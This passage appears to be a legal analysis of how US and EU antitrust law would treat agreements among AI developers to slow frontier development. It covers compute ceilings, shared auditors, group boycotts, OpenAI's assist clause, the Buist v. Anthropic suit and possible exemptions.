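Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed pacing agreements, explains the two tests courts use.

Agreements between competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or cut output are illegal in themselves, or *per se*, if they serve no larger joint project. A court won't hear evidence that such an agreement was harmless or well meant. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining the market and the reasons for the restraint to decide whether it helps competition more than it harms it. Plaintiffs rarely win under the rule of reason, so the choice of test often decides the case.

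If a court finds an agreement illegal, customers and competitors can recover three times what it cost them, and each participant can be liable for the whole amount. The Justice Department can also prosecute, though it usually does so only in clear cases such as secret price-fixing.

A safety motive gives such an agreement only limited protection under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. The case for pacing AI is uncomfortably similar because it rests on the claim that racing makes developers careless.

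The government has also challenged an agreement about the pace of innovation. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, partly by agreeing to install new devices only on a date that suited all of them. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt. A court could find a pacing agreement similar in form, even though it is meant to reduce a danger and the carmakers' alleged delay made the air dirtier.

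### The ceiling, the auditor and the data

A plaintiff would call the ceiling in the sample compute clause a limit on output. The developers could reply that compute is only an input, and that each remains free to build a better model with the same amount of compute. This reply may not be enough, because Holland & Knight also counts a limit on the quality or pace of production as an output restriction.

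The developers' better argument is that the ceiling is a necessary part of a larger safety project. Courts apply the more lenient rule of reason to a restraint that a legitimate collaboration needs in order to work. Holland & Knight distinguishes an agreement to slow down from an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own schedule. The sample clause looks more like an agreement to slow down. Judges are reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without examining its effects, so they might still apply the rule of reason, but the developers couldn't count on it.

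A shared auditor is much easier to defend, because hiring the same expert doesn't limit what anyone produces. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) lists ways that labs could work together, including testing one another's models, reporting incidents to one another and pooling compute for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic piloted such cross-testing in 2025. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause, citing a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In one version of that proposal, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails.

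A court would probably treat the two parts of this design differently. The shared testing resembles ordinary safety work. The joint pause raises the same legal issue as the ceiling, although it is easier to justify because it follows a specific failed test and ends when the developers have fixed the problem. Developers could therefore start with the shared tests and add the pause once they have legal protection for it.

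Exchanging compute data falls in between. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information, but they worry that companies will compete less if they know their rivals' plans. Compute figures can reveal details such as a model's size. Suppose a developer reports that it used 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a quarter, all on one training run. If a rival guesses that the developer used 60 tokens per parameter, as in the 500-billion-parameter example, it can use the standard formula to work out that the new model has about 900 billion parameters. The auditor should therefore keep the figures and tell the other parties only whether each developer stayed under the ceiling.

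Companies have less official guidance than they used to on collaborating with competitors. As Felstead notes, the Justice Department and the FTC recognised until 2024 that competitors sometimes need to collaborate and that consumers may benefit. The agencies then withdrew the guidelines containing that position. In 2023 they had also withdrawn advice on when companies could safely exchange data through a third party.

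### Refusing to supply a developer that cheats

Suppose four developers learn that a fifth has trained a model with twice the compute their agreement allows. They agree to stop selling it access to their models and persuade the cloud providers to stop renting it chips. Antitrust lawyers call this a group boycott.

In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of American dress designers, organised a boycott to stop shops from selling copies of its members' dresses. It sent investigators into shops, ran tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, audited its members' books and fined members that supplied a blacklisted shop. In 1941 the Supreme Court held the scheme illegal, and said it would be illegal even if copying the dresses was against the law. One of the Court's objections was that the Guild had set up a private government with its own trials and punishments. An agreement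 between AI developers that had investigators, arbitrators and a joint cut-off would look rather similar.

The Court was more lenient in 1985, when it refused to automatically condemn a buying cooperative of office-supply shops for expelling a member. It reasoned that the cooperative might not control anything the shop needed to compete. By that reasoning, a joint refusal to sell a developer access to rival chatbots might also avoid automatic condemnation, since the developer has its own model. A joint refusal to supply chips probably wouldn't, because the developer needs them to compete.

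Punishing a breach can therefore carry more legal risk than promising to keep the ceiling. The ceiling restricts only the companies that accepted it, and any customers it harms may each have lost a few dollars. A boycott causes a large loss to a single company with good lawyers. If that company loses $2 billion in sales, it can claim triple damages of $6 billion. It could also challenge the ceiling itself, because courts won't enforce a contract that requires illegal conduct and sometimes let a party to such a contract sue over it. A developer that broke the ceiling might avoid paying the agreed damages and also collect damages from the other companies.

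A company can usually stop dealing with another lawfully if it makes that decision by itself. Anthropic, for example, didn't need its competitors' agreement to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025. A cloud provider could likewise suspend a customer under its own contract after an auditor's finding, as long as it hadn't promised the customer's rivals that it would.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

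OpenAI promised to stop competing altogether in certain circumstances before the pacing debate began. Under its 2018 charter, if another "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it, in the words Felstead quotes. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

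OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it is probably lawful as it stands, because a company may leave a market on its own initiative. But OpenAI would have to deal with the rival to assist it, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. In those agreements, competitors would be agreeing that one of them should stop competing. In 1980 a company that taught courses for Georgia's bar exam agreed to share its revenue with a national competitor, which left the state. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400, and in 1990 the Supreme Court held the deal illegal *per se*. OpenAI could argue that it was joining a research project, not selling its place in the market. A full merger might be safer, because it would go through the government's usual review.

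Under the assist clause, OpenAI also decides whether a rival is value-aligned and close to AGI, and no rival can demand its help.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in the federal court for northern California. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown.

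According to Stan (2026), *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, every fact in the complaint comes from an executive's public statement or a press report. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his competitors' approving replies as acceptances. Amodei had written that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew coordination was legally risky and went ahead anyway.

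The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", the same argument that defeated the engineers in 1978. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. They also don't object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). American courts generally protect such requests even when competitors make them together.

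The plaintiffs would probably have the most trouble proving that an agreement exists. Musk's reply doesn't commit his company to anything, and the public statements contain no ceiling, start date or penalty. Companies can follow one another's lead without breaking section 1. The several weeks of private talks are stronger evidence, but they may have covered only safety techniques. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received worse models than they would have without an agreement.

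If companies signed a compute agreement, future plaintiffs would not have to prove that an agreement exists. The possible damages would grow with the number of customers. For example, if 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, they would lose $240 million in total, and the companies could owe three times that, or $720 million.

The case is at an early stage, and no court appears to have decided whether the companies made an illegal agreement. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a federal judge had refused to separate the claims in what appears to be the same case.

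### The request for an exemption

In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators only for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows, as Felstead recounts. Amodei went further in his essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations might protect an exchange of compute data but would do little to protect a ceiling on compute.

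The administration's response has been hostile. CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an antitrust exemption and new regulations at once. He was giving his personal opinion and noted that President Trump would set the policy. The term "moat-digging" in Koenig's headline expresses the same accusation, that the companies want to keep newcomers out.

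Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). No such exemption appears to have become law.

Existing law is probably enough for warnings and shared tests, but permission to share information doesn't cover a joint limit on compute. Lehane thought OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could talk about safety without an antitrust waiver. Several experts in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* pointed out that the antitrust authorities had already said companies may share information on cybersecurity. Miller, a lawyer, also finds more room for joint safety work in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* than the dispute over a waiver suggests.

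The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects anonymous opinions from antitrust experts on slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would help. Companies could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can amend it more easily than Congress can amend a law. But a review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it wouldn't have stopped the private lawsuit in *Buist*.

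**An exemption is necessary.** One of the Chamber's experts wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination. Holland & Knight says existing protections are only partial, which makes new legislation potentially important. The engineers' case supports this view, since a court may refuse to weigh a lower risk of catastrophe against a loss of competition. For a binding ceiling, this is the most convincing of the four positions.

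**An exemption could protect the incumbents.** Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies. The danger depends on the terms. A ceiling that applied only to the five largest developers would give smaller ones a chance to catch up. If the five could also decide who may buy chips, or set safety tests that only they could afford, Gomez's objection would be hard to answer.

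### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for such an agreement. The two companies and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the agreement, had settled on tank sizes for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust and so avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission didn't need to show that they had fixed prices.

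European law makes an exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. According to the EU regulation on joint research that Felstead quotes, progress is likely to be greatest when partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Joint safety research could fit that description, but a ceiling on each company's own research is unlikely to. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide sales, and an American exemption would not protect companies from them.

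### The lawful routes

The table compares five routes under American law.

| Route | Joint investigation? | Joint sanctions? | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Yes, into each developer's own promise | No, though each developer can post its own bond | Contracts that depend on one another |
| Standards body | Partly, through common rules for counting and testing | No | The companies that take part, and any boycott |
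| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Partly, through shared research and tools | No | Limits on members' own research |
| Limits that the government orders or sponsors | Yes | Yes, within the government's legal powers | Anything that goes beyond those powers |
| New legislation | Yes | Yes, if the law allows them | Whatever the law omits, and conduct abroad |

**Separate contracts.** Each developer could publish its own ceiling and hire the same auditor to check it. But if each contract takes effect only when the other developers sign theirs, a court may treat them all as one agreement. In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict sales to discount clubs, on the understanding that their competitors would too. An appeals court upheld a finding that this was a joint boycott. Contracts that don't depend on one another are safer, but they let a developer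 drop its ceiling without breaching any obligation to its competitors.

**Standards bodies.** A standards body could define how to count FLOP and what an auditor should test. A 2004 law protects such bodies from triple damages, but not the companies that take part. Companies can also abuse a standards body to block a rival's product. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down a plastic alternative, and the Supreme Court allowed the plastic conduit's manufacturer to recover damages. One of the Chamber's experts warns that companies have long justified anticompetitive standards as safety measures.

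The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The Act could cover developers that build verification tools together. It excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the project's secrets. It therefore wouldn't cover a compute ceiling.

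Developers don't break section 1 of the Sherman Act by obeying a valid government order, but informal approval from officials isn't enough to protect them. Oil companies that propped up petrol prices in the 1930s said federal officials had known and approved, but the Supreme Court held in 1940 that those officials had no power to exempt them. President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would therefore probably not protect a compute ceiling that the companies added later.

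The Defense Production Act provides a more formal kind of official approval. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used this procedure to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Nobody appears to have used it to limit AI development, and the administration is unlikely to do so, since it calls the exemption request moat-digging.

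A court could also impose a limit. On 12 November nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). If the nonprofits won, the companies would be following a court order rather than an agreement with each other. Several of these companies are also defending themselves against a lawsuit for slowing down.

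**New legislation.** Congress could give the clearest protection by passing a narrow antitrust exemption. The law could cover a published ceiling and a fixed list of penalties, require a government official to approve each joint cut-off, let new developers join on equal terms, and expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. It should forbid the parties from discussing prices or restricting anyone who hasn't signed.

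Developers that want to begin without legislation could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor for investigations, have a standards body set the counting rules, and seek a review letter to reduce the risk of a government lawsuit. Each could also back its own published ceiling with a bond that, if it breached the ceiling, would go to safety research rather than to its rivals. Joint penalties, especially a joint refusal to supply chips, should wait for a statute or a valid government order.
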